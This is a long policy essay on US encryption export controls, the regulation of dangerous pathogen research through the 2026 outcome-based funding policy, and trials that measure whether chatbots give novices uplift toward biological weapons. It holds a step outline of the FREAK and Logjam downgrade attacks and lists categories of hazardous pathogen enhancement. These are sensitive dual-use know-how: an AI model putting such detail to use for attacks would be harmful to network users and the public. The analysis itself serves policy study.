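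Computers store a key as a row of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, which is 65,536 times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. For 128-bit keys, which are now ordinary, it would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

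Blaze and colleagues point out that 128-bit encryption typically takes little more computing than 40-bit encryption, so people rarely have a reason to use the weaker kind unless a rule requires it.

### What changed in the 1970s

At the start of the twentieth century, people encrypted messages by hand, slowly and with many mistakes. Even in the early 1970s, good ciphers required special equipment or training, and the most advanced American techniques were secret. The two parties also had to share a key in advance, for instance by meeting or sending a courier. Governments and armies could manage this, but most other people did not try. So even without a law requiring it, intelligence agencies could count on most of the world's traffic being readable.

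Two developments removed these obstacles. In 1977 the American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from IBM that any company could build into its products. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, and that the final version had a 56-bit key after the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recommended changes.

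A year earlier, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of *public-key cryptography*. Each person has two linked keys, a public one that scrambles messages and a private one that unscrambles them. A customer can scramble a message with a shop's public key, and only the shop can unscramble it, even if the two have never been in contact before. Because this method is slower than encryption with a single shared key, computers usually use it to agree on a shared key, then encrypt the rest of the conversation with that.

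Governments already had strong encryption. The qualitative change was that strangers could now use it without training or a prior meeting, with a computer doing all the work. This removed the constraint that mass interception had relied on.

The NSA first tried to control cryptography research. One of its employees warned an engineering society that a conference talk on public-key work by Hellman's group might break export law, but the talk went ahead. The agency then hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers submit papers voluntarily. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), officials soon saw that they could not control what people published but could still control what companies sold abroad.

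### Forty bits

The United States had two lists of controlled exports. The State Department's Munitions List covered weapons, and an exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the customer. The Commerce Department's list covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and its rules were much less strict. The government put encryption on the Munitions List, regardless of its purpose. Licences could take weeks or months, and a software company that sold through resellers often did not know who its final customers were.

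In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on an exception that let mass-market programs move to the lighter list if they used one of two approved RSA ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent its maker test data and a key, and the maker had to return the data correctly encrypted.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress requested, reports that the study committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none. The committee thought the limit was probably a political compromise. By comparison, the European Commission's limit of 20 changes to a plant's DNA at least began with a review of 90 studies.

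### The banker and the general

Diffie and Landau compare the policy to classifying guns by calibre. Calibre separates civilian from military weapons fairly well, because hunters use small arms and only armies use artillery. Key length does not separate civilian from military ciphers, because a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a government sending a top-secret message.

The protection a message needs depends on its value and how long it must stay secret. When volunteers broke a 56-bit key after about 250 days in October 1997, The New York Times (1997) observed that such a key would be good enough for a company hiding its earnings for a day, but not for the formula of Coca-Cola. Civilians will therefore sometimes need longer keys than soldiers, since a patient's diagnosis may need to stay secret for a lifetime and an order to move troops tomorrow may need to stay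 secret for only a day.

The government had already made exceptions to its key-length limits based on who would use a product and for what. Products meant only for banking could have keys of any length, and American companies could usually get licences to use strong encryption in their own foreign offices. The National Research Council saw that the banking exception would be hard to contain once ordinary shops and their customers were sending payments over the internet.

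The 40-bit rule may also have been too generous for the NSA's purposes. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, so the system can record it. But once many people encrypt, even with weak keys, the system cannot pick out the messages that matter, and its disks fill up. So if 40-bit encryption had spread to even a few per cent of the world's traffic, it would have seriously hindered interception.

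This argument is plausible, but the figures in Blaze and colleagues suggest a limit to it. They estimated that $10 million of custom chips could find a 40-bit key in 0.005 seconds, or about 17 million keys a day. That would be plenty for reading the messages of selected targets, but not clearly enough for sifting all traffic. The argument was never properly tested, because encryption of any strength remained rare throughout the decade.

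### Searching every key

In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to find a 40-bit key. Computing power at a given price was doubling about every 18 months, and each doubling cancelled the protection of one bit, or about 14 bits in 20 years. Limits on the performance of exported computers and chips age in a similar way. From 1995 people began breaking keys in public to demonstrate the problem. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists the attempts and their speeds.

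| Date | Key | Who searched | Time to find the key | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | A French researcher with about 120 workstations | 8 days | 15 days |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 68 hours |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | A Berkeley student with about 250 idle machines | 3.5 hours | 11 hours |
| Spring 1997 | 56-bit | Volunteers, with up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days | 174 days |
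| Early 1998 | 56-bit | Volunteers in the group distributed.net | 39 days | 44 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 9 days |
| January 1999 | 56-bit | The same machine with distributed.net | 22 hours | 4 days |

The last column, calculated from the average speeds, is the fairer measure, because the time to find a key depends on luck. The searchers had tried 22 per cent of the keys when they found the right one in January 1999, and 88 per cent in early 1998.

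The speed of searching for 56-bit keys rose about fortyfold between spring 1997 and January 1999. Cheaper chips alone would have little more than doubled it. The rest of the increase came from volunteers pooling their machines over the internet and from engineers designing chips for this one task, so a regulator who had allowed for falling prices would still have set the key-length limit too low.

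Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key on the day RSA Data Security issued it as a challenge. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) reports that the hidden message was "This is why you should use a longer key."

Official estimates for 56-bit keys were much more reassuring. In 1996 the NSA calculated that a Cray supercomputer would need up to 453 days to search them all. Blaze and Diffie (1996), in *NSA response to key length report*, objected that supercomputers are a poor and expensive way to search for keys, so the estimate was a poor guide to what a sensible attacker would do. The realistic baseline was cheap specialised chips, and Blaze and colleagues had already estimated that a company with $300,000 to spend on custom ones could find a 56-bit key in three hours.

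The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, settled the matter by building the July 1998 machine in less than a year for under $250,000. In EFF's announcement, Diffie said the machine mattered more than the volunteers' searches because it could work unnoticed. A search by thousands of people on the internet can't be hidden, so it is no use for reading a real secret message.

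### Books, disks and a postgraduate's cipher

EFF published the machine's design as a printed book and kept it off the internet, because posting it there might have been a crime under the export rules. The rules had treated printed and electronic copies differently for years. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same computer code. The department said he could send the book anywhere, but the disk was subject to strict export controls.

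In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. The program went only onto American sites, but copies soon turned up abroad, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan easily, and the government did not challenge it.

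Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a cipher online without a licence, arguing that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. He won in a federal district court in 1996 and again on appeal in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the panel could do so, the government changed the export rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide, so the constitutional question stayed open.

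Export law assumed a product with a manufacturer who could apply for a licence and be punished for not having one. Diffie and Landau argue that free software undermined that assumption, since scattered programmers wrote it together and published it for anyone to copy. None of this depended on key length. An American group could even release an operating system without encryption, and foreign programmers could add it later.

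### Clipper

In April 1993 the White House tried a different approach and proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between the Commerce Department's standards institute and the Treasury, which would release their halves to police who had legal authority to listen. During a call the chip would also transmit a block of data that officials could use to identify its key.

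Clipper addressed officials' aim, access to messages, more directly than the 40-bit rule, which used a short key as a proxy for access. But the scheme was voluntary, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held when many others were on sale. Two of the 320 public comments on the scheme were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could search by brute force for a way around the access mechanism and still use the strong cipher, which would deny the government access.

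The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, a few months before Blaze's discovery, but hardly anyone bought it. Officials then offered software companies freer exports of products with keys up to 64 bits if they lodged copies of the keys with approved third parties. In 1997 a group of experts that included Blaze and Diffie concluded that any such system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use for everybody.

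### Could buyers get it elsewhere?

For goods on the Commerce Department's list, the law required officials to consider *foreign availability*, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country. Congress had first recommended this in 1969. For goods on the Munitions List, the State Department could choose whether to consider it. So the government could refuse an encryption licence even if the customer would then buy the same thing in Switzerland.

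A foreign-availability test is a legal requirement to compare the effects of allowing a sale with the effects of blocking it. If the buyer will get an equivalent product anyway, the American sale adds no risk and blocking it only costs the American company money. Foreign suppliers were not new to cryptography, since the US Army's field cipher machine in the Second World War was a design licensed from Hagelin, a European manufacturer.

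Critics of the controls therefore counted products. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and judged these products about as good as American ones on average.

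The National Research Council was less impressed by the numbers. Its committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found a British one that accepted a single-character key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the seller. It said American stand-alone products were probably no better. More importantly, most of the foreign products were separate programs that people had to find, install and remember to use. The government's study had found no foreign general-purpose software, such as an office program, with encryption built in.

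The new danger to interception was encryption that ordinary people used without effort. A separate program that a determined user could download was a poor equivalent for encryption built into software that millions of people already had. Major foreign powers and careful criminals could get strong encryption anyway, so the American controls made little difference to them, but they probably made a real difference for everyone else. A foreign-availability test therefore gives a different answer for each of these groups, which a simple count of products doesn't show.

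### The rules give way, 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let officials recover the keys. The government dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key. By then customers around the world expected 128 bits.

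The US government also tried to get other countries to restrict strong encryption. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls and would take up intrusion software in 2013, to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. It hoped that members would start restricting anything longer. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an interception network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, and many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies. This gave European governments a reason to want stronger encryption.

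A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. The White House gave way in September 1999, before the House could vote. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor. Companies could export retail products of any strength after a single review, though equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. Anyone could post free source code online after notifying the Commerce Department. Controls on other products depended mainly on the customer, and sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

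Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because national communications systems are the main target of American interception. The new test still had difficult cases, such as a telephone company partly owned by a government. But it depended on the customer and the use, which officials had always needed to know.

### Export keys in 2015

The old limits survived in the software that protects web traffic. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on which cipher to use. Engineers who designed the protocols for this in the 1990s had to include "export-grade" options so that software could comply with American law. These options limited public keys to 512 bits, which is weak because public-key ciphers can be attacked with mathematical shortcuts and so need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers. After 2000 no American rule required these options, but many websites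 left them switched on in case an old browser needed them.

In March 2015 researchers revealed an attack on these options called FREAK, and in May another called Logjam. Both work in much the same way:

1. The attacker sits somewhere on the network between a browser and a website, and intercepts the browser's opening message.
2. The attacker changes the message so that it asks for export-grade encryption, which the browser never requested.
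3. The website replies with a 512-bit key, and the browser accepts it as if it were a normal reply. In FREAK this happens because of a programming bug. In Logjam the protocol itself is at fault, since the website's signature on the key does not cover which option it has chosen.
4. The attacker breaks the weak key, and can then read or alter everything that passes.

Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* reports that on 3 March 2015, 36.7 per cent of web servers with trusted security certificates still supported the export-grade encryption that the FREAK attack exploits. A week later, 6.5 per cent did. Breaking one server's key cost about $100 in rented computing.

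*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reports a scan of the million most popular web domains, which found 539,000 secure sites. Of these, 8.4 per cent, or about 45,000, were vulnerable to Logjam. The attack needed little computation per connection because most of the work depends only on a large prime number that the website uses, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites used the same one. After a week of computing on that number, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

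Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls earlier, since engineers drafted the protocol while Bernstein's case was still in court. That seems right, but website operators and software developers share the blame for leaving the export-grade options in place for 15 years after the rules changed.

### Which aim?

Although Diffie spoke against Clipper before Congress and had no sympathy for the export controls, he and Landau say that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years and that it held back strong encryption inside the United States as well as abroad.

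No law limited the encryption Americans could buy. But American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive, so many gave everyone the weaker one. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption and offered a 40-bit version as a download. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that users could replace, but the National Research Council expected that many would not bother. The FBI told the council's committee that the controls "may well have slowed" encryption sales in the United States.

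It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. The committee pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, even where strong products were on sale, and thought indifference to security was probably part of the reason.

According to the National Research Council, officials mainly wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they knew they could not stop, and to monitor and influence what companies built. The controls did fairly well at both. The committee described the ultimate goal as keeping strong encryption away from the people and governments that American intelligence wanted to listen to. The record on that goal is mixed, since major powers used their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect. The 40-bit line failed from the start to separate military from civilian encryption.

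The burden of getting a licence also contributed more to the delay than the 40-bit limit did. Small companies in particular tended to leave encryption out altogether, whatever the key length, for fear of breaking the rules. A rule based only on who the customer was might have slowed the spread of encryption less, because companies could have built strong encryption into ordinary products.

The delay harmed people who were never the target. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and its chairman had served in the Reagan administration, yet it concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. By 2000 the NSA had stopped resisting. Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* recounts that the agency approved that year's changes knowing they would make some traffic unreadable. After the attacks of September 2001,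 Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress supported the idea, and he dropped it within weeks.

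## Dangerous pathogen research: from lists of names to lists of outcomes

Export officials could count the bits in an encryption key, but no similar number measures how dangerous a microbe is. When the US Congress wanted to keep deadly organisms away from terrorists in the 1990s, it told officials to list them by name. That list still determines who may possess them. Separate rules on which experiments the government will fund also began with names. In July 2026 the government dropped the names from those rules and defined dangerous work by seven outcomes, whatever the organism.

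### The select agent list

In 1995 an alleged white supremacist illegally obtained three vials of inactivated plague bacteria. Possessing them was not a crime, so the charge was mail fraud. According to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), the case led Congress to pass a law in 1996 requiring the health department to list dangerous organisms, called *select agents*, and control their transfer between laboratories. After somebody sent anthrax through the post in October 2001 and five people died, Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

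By law, officials must weigh how badly an organism harms people, how contagious it is, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it when deciding whether to list it. In 2010 the list had about 80 organisms and toxins, including the causes of anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, secure it, keep records and send the names of its staff to the FBI for a background check. Breaking the rules can bring up to ten years in prison. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, counted 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. It reports that work with listed organisms and toxins has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public since 2003.

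A list of named pathogens makes it easier to control who has them. Under a 1989 law against biological weapons, prosecutors had to prove that a suspect's intentions were not peaceful. With a list, they only have to show that an unregistered person had a listed organism, and a laboratory manager can check the label on a vial against the official names.

Officials can list an organism only after someone has found and studied it. They left the virus that causes SARS off the select agent list in early 2004, a year after it spread around the world, because restrictions might have slowed work on tests and vaccines. According to the encyclopedia entry *Select Agent Program*, they added it in October 2012. Removing names is slow too. The Federal Register (2024) shows that the agriculture department opened a docket in 2019 on dropping several animal and plant diseases, proposed the changes in January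 2024 and published its revision that December.

### When a sequence is enough

The list relied on the fact that anyone who wanted an organism had to get a physical sample of it. That constraint was never complete. As the National Research Council points out, weapons-grade uranium does not occur in nature, but many pathogens live in the wild and in hospitals. Pathogens also reproduce, so counting vials proves little.

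DNA synthesis weakened the constraint further. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends as text, and in 2002 scientists reported building a virus from its published sequence. An organism could now exist in a new place without anybody shipping a sample. This is a qualitatively new feature for organisms that have died out or survive only in a guarded freezer, because it removes the barrier the rules relied on. For organisms that still circulate widely, synthesis adds another way to get something people could already obtain.

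In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked whether regulators could replace lists of names with a test of what a DNA sequence would do. In 2010 the National Research Council answered that it was feasible to assign a new sequence to a known group, but not to predict how dangerous the sequence would be.

Part of the reason is that "select agent" is a legal label. Officials consider biology, but also economic damage and history, which can't be read from a genome. Even an organism's biological properties depend on its interactions with its host, with a whole population and with the environment. There is also no clear line to predict, since one microbe may be deadly but spread poorly while another spreads easily but causes mild illness. The council concluded that experience with an organism would be the only reliable guide to its danger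 for the foreseeable future, and that prediction good enough for regulators might be decades or more than a century away.

The council also warned that "prediction and design go hand in hand", because anyone who could reliably tell a dangerous sequence from a harmless one could use that ability to design dangerous ones. It therefore advised against research whose only purpose was to improve the regulations.

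The council suggested a more modest use of sequences, to define the boundary around each listed name. Biologists would decide how much of an organism's genome had to be present, and how similar it had to be to known versions, for the name to apply. A company selling synthetic DNA could then tell whether the rules covered an order. The council also sketched a "yellow flag" database, with no legal force, for worrying sequences that were not on the list. It did not recommend adopting either system, since it had not studied the costs.

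### Fifteen names and seven experiments

The list controls who holds an organism, but a well-meaning registered scientist can still make it more dangerous or publish results that help others do so. In 2001 an experiment on mousepox produced a strain that could overcome vaccination, which raised fears about similar changes to smallpox. In a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink described seven "experiments of concern" by what they would achieve, such as making a vaccine ineffective, and recommended that experts review them in advance.

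Such research is dual use, like the goods on the Commerce Department's export list. Critics of the riskiest work usually call it *gain-of-function* research, meaning research that gives an organism new or stronger traits. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that the term came out of policy arguments and mostly describes benign research.

The government did little with the Fink committee's idea until a dispute over bird flu. The H5N1 virus occasionally infects people but does not pass easily between them. In late 2011 the public learned that two teams had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, a common substitute for people in flu research. The biosecurity board first asked the journals to leave out details, then supported publication in March 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

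Supporters said the studies showed that the virus could evolve this ability by itself and which changes health officials should watch for. Critics replied that nobody knows whether those strains will ever arise in nature, while the laboratory ones exist and could escape. The right baseline is therefore the chance that the virus would make the same changes unaided, which nobody can estimate well. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that the disagreement has lasted. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, though one expert was convinced that COVID-19 had.

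The government's first dual-use policy, in March 2012, applied only to research that involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment, such as increasing an agent's lethality or its ability to spread. A review could lead to a plan for reducing the risk or, if that was not enough, to classifying the research or ending its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reported that further rules for H5N1 and the other 14 agents were a direct response to the ferret studies, and that some advocates of tougher oversight were unhappy with them. A September 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for finding such work in their own laboratories.

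The double test was easy to apply, because a scientist whose organism was not among the 15 did not need to check anything else. But it was too narrow. None of the 15 was a coronavirus, so the policy did not cover a 2015 study of a modified SARS virus, which GAO classifies as gain-of-function research of concern.

### A pause and a definition

In autumn 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading. It used the pause to work out a permanent rule. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before it funded them, and the pause ended. Two scientists who advise the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the framework's principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

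The 2017 framework had no list of pathogens and instead covered research likely to increase the spread or severity of any pathogen that was already likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death. Funding agencies decided which projects to refer to the department's reviewers. GAO found that NIH had referred four by July 2025. Three went ahead after changes, and the fourth received no funding.

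Over most of that period NIH supported between 200 and 300 projects and proposals a year involving the agents and toxins named in the dual-use rules. Neither figure measures how much dangerous work there was. Selecting projects by name includes every study of a listed organism, even harmless ones, and the four referrals may mean either that dangerous projects are rare or that officials read the definition narrowly. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department settle on standard terms for identifying these projects, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

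The White House tried to combine the two systems in May 2024. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) summarises the change as replacing a short list of pathogens with broad categories, and including threats to crops and livestock. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of government policy on such research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new policy deserved an A minus and was clearer than the old guidance. The policy was due to take effect a year later. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by executive order and told the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days, but the replacement took nearly fifteen months.

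### Seven outcomes in any organism

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
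3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it hardier or better at spreading;
5. changing the species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Some scientists fear they could threaten all natural life.

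These outcomes closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The big change is in the organisms.

| Rule | Organisms covered | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules, still in force | Names on a list, about 80 in 2010 | Possession, use and transfer |
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | 15 names | Seven kinds of experiment |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Work likely to increase spread or severity |
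| Review framework, 2017 | Any likely cause of a pandemic | Work likely to increase spread or severity |
| 2024 policy | Broad categories | Specified kinds of experiment |
| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Seven outcomes, if the consequences could be serious |

The 2026 definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials. Read literally, that includes bread mould, so which research counts as dangerous depends almost entirely on the clause about consequences.

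Suppose a plant scientist wants to study how a common wheat mildew becomes resistant to a fungicide, so that farmers know when to change products. Under the 2012 policy, the scientist would have checked a list of 15 names and found no mildew. Under the 2026 policy, the study appears to seek the third outcome, so the scientist has to judge whether it could cause serious harm. The policy's examples of harm include trade losses in an important farm commodity. If resistant mildew is already common in the fields, the laboratory strain adds very little risk, but the definition does not require the scientist to compare the strain with that baseline.

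Work that poses a "substantial risk" of leading to one of the outcomes is banned. If work only "could potentially" lead to one, a single new board, independent of the agency paying for the research, must review it first and recommend whether to fund it. The policy sets no figure for either threshold, and defines potential only as more than a trivial likelihood in the eyes of experts.

### Who makes the forecast

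An outcome test covers a hazard wherever it appears. It would have applied to SARS in 2004 and the coronavirus work of 2015 without officials having to add a name to a list. The drawback is that somebody must predict an experiment's result before doing it, and people mostly do experiments because they do not know what will happen. The National Research Council's doubts about prediction are less serious here, because a scientist who alters a known organism can draw on experience with it.

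Under the 2026 policy, the researcher makes the first forecast and must state in writing whether a proposal falls under either definition. If a project unexpectedly produces one of the outcomes, the researcher must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years if the researcher fails to recognise and report the outcome. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

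These penalties push researchers towards caution. A researcher who declares too much waits for a review that is supposed to take 90 days, but one who declares too little may lose a career's funding. Under the 2017 framework, officials chose which projects to refer for review, and they referred four. After the 2025 order, NIH suspended 40 projects in a single month. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the selection, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. So the number of projects that an outcome test catches depends heavily on who applies it and what they lose if they are wrong.

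Lipsitch made a similar point about the 2026 policy, saying its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was to chill infectious disease research. In a statement, the American Society for Microbiology found the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and the penalties high (ASM, 2026). Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported that Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, wanted to know which gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill.

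The government responds that the gap was the limited list of pathogens. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy by arguing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all. Some campaigners for tighter control also reject the complaint about vagueness. Writing for Biosafety Now, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson called it nonsense when critics made it against the 2025 order, and said that the detailed 2024 policy had not dealt with the dangerous work.

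The critics have the stronger argument about wording, since two careful scientists could read the policy and classify the same tuberculosis study differently. But the defenders are right about the list. It is still unclear how much guidance the agencies will supply. One section of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which fell in mid-November. The suspended projects will remain on hold until the guidance and the review board exist.

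A list and an outcome test can also serve different purposes, and the 2026 policy leaves the select agent rules in force. An inspector looking into a freezer needs names to check for, while a funder deciding whether to pay for an experiment needs to know what it might produce. NIH (2026) has proposed replacing its safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which grew out of the Asilomar meeting, with rules based on hazards instead of a technique. These would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk work.

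The policy's largest gap is that it is only a condition on federal money, so stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Institutions that take federal funds must report dangerous work paid for by others, but a company that takes none is only encouraged to follow the same procedures.

### Designs that exist only on a computer

The policy applies when a laboratory plans to make an organism designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. A White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

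The exemption makes sense if making and testing an organism are the hardest steps. A design in a file cannot infect anybody, and similar methods help scientists design medicines. In 2010 the National Research Council considered creating an entirely new pathogen "science fiction" and did not think the select agent rules should try to cover it. It argued that the best defence was the laboratory safety and public health measures that already deal with new natural diseases.

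But if making an organism becomes routine, the hardest step could become working out what to make. The 2026 policy would then miss the hardest step and cover the easier ones only when a federally funded laboratory proposed to carry them out. Regulating the design step would be difficult because a design is information that people can copy, as American officials found when they tried to stop the export of encryption software.

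That makes the point at which a design becomes a physical thing, usually an order for synthetic DNA, more important. Many suppliers voluntarily compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, the kind of classification that the National Research Council had called feasible. This screening relies on similarity, so it is weakest against a design that resembles nothing known. In 2025 researchers found gaps in it, and the makers of the screening software updated their tools to close most of them.

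In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies and a group of scientists signed a letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Martin Hellman, the co-inventor of public-key cryptography, among the signatories. They warned that AI might erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. Researchers have tested this claim by giving chatbots to novices.

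## Chatbots and biological weapons: experiments against an internet baseline

The "knowledge barriers" in the June 2026 letter are the years of training that separate people who would like to make a biological weapon from people who could. Few people have that training, and most of them have careers to lose and colleagues who would notice if they tried. Other precautions have relied on this scarcity, though nobody planned it as a defence. A chatbot that gives anyone expert answers might end it. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the head of Britain's security service gave a warning in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat.

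Sceptics usually object that chatbots learned their biology from textbooks, journals and websites that anyone could already read, so they add almost no risk. Others say that reading was never the hard part, because laboratory work depends on practical skill and on judgement that nobody writes down. Both claims concern what a person can do with a chatbot that the same person could not do with a search engine, so researchers can test them by experiment.

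### How an uplift trial works

Researchers took the design of uplift trials from medicine. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as students who have never worked in a laboratory, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use a chatbot. If people chose their own group, the keener ones might pick the chatbot, and researchers would mistake the effect of their effort for the effect of the chatbot.

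The control group has internet access because a real attacker would have it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the internet the "most easily accessible alternative" to a chatbot.

Everyone then does the same task. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they ask for either a written plan, which experts mark against a list of necessary steps, or laboratory work with harmless materials that calls for similar skills. The markers should not know which group produced the work, because a marker who expects chatbots to help may mark the chatbot group's work generously. The researchers then compare the two groups and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty.

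Suppose 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 15 in 100 succeed with a chatbot. The uplift can be reported as five percentage points or as a success rate 1.5 times the baseline. When hardly anyone succeeds with the internet alone, the ratio can be large even if the chatbot adds few successes.

### Plans on paper

The early trials assessed written plans, which are cheap to collect and endanger nobody. In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They asked 36 people, working in teams of three, to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots from 2023. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was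 statistically significant.

In the same month OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4, then its best model, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Markers scored their answers out of 10. Biologists who used GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more for accuracy and 0.82 more for completeness than biologists who did not. For students, the gains were 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. None of these gains was statistically significant, though the biologists' were larger.

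RAND tested only 12 teams and OpenAI tested about 25 people in each of four groups, so only a large effect would have stood out from chance. The two results therefore don't show that chatbots add nothing to a web search.

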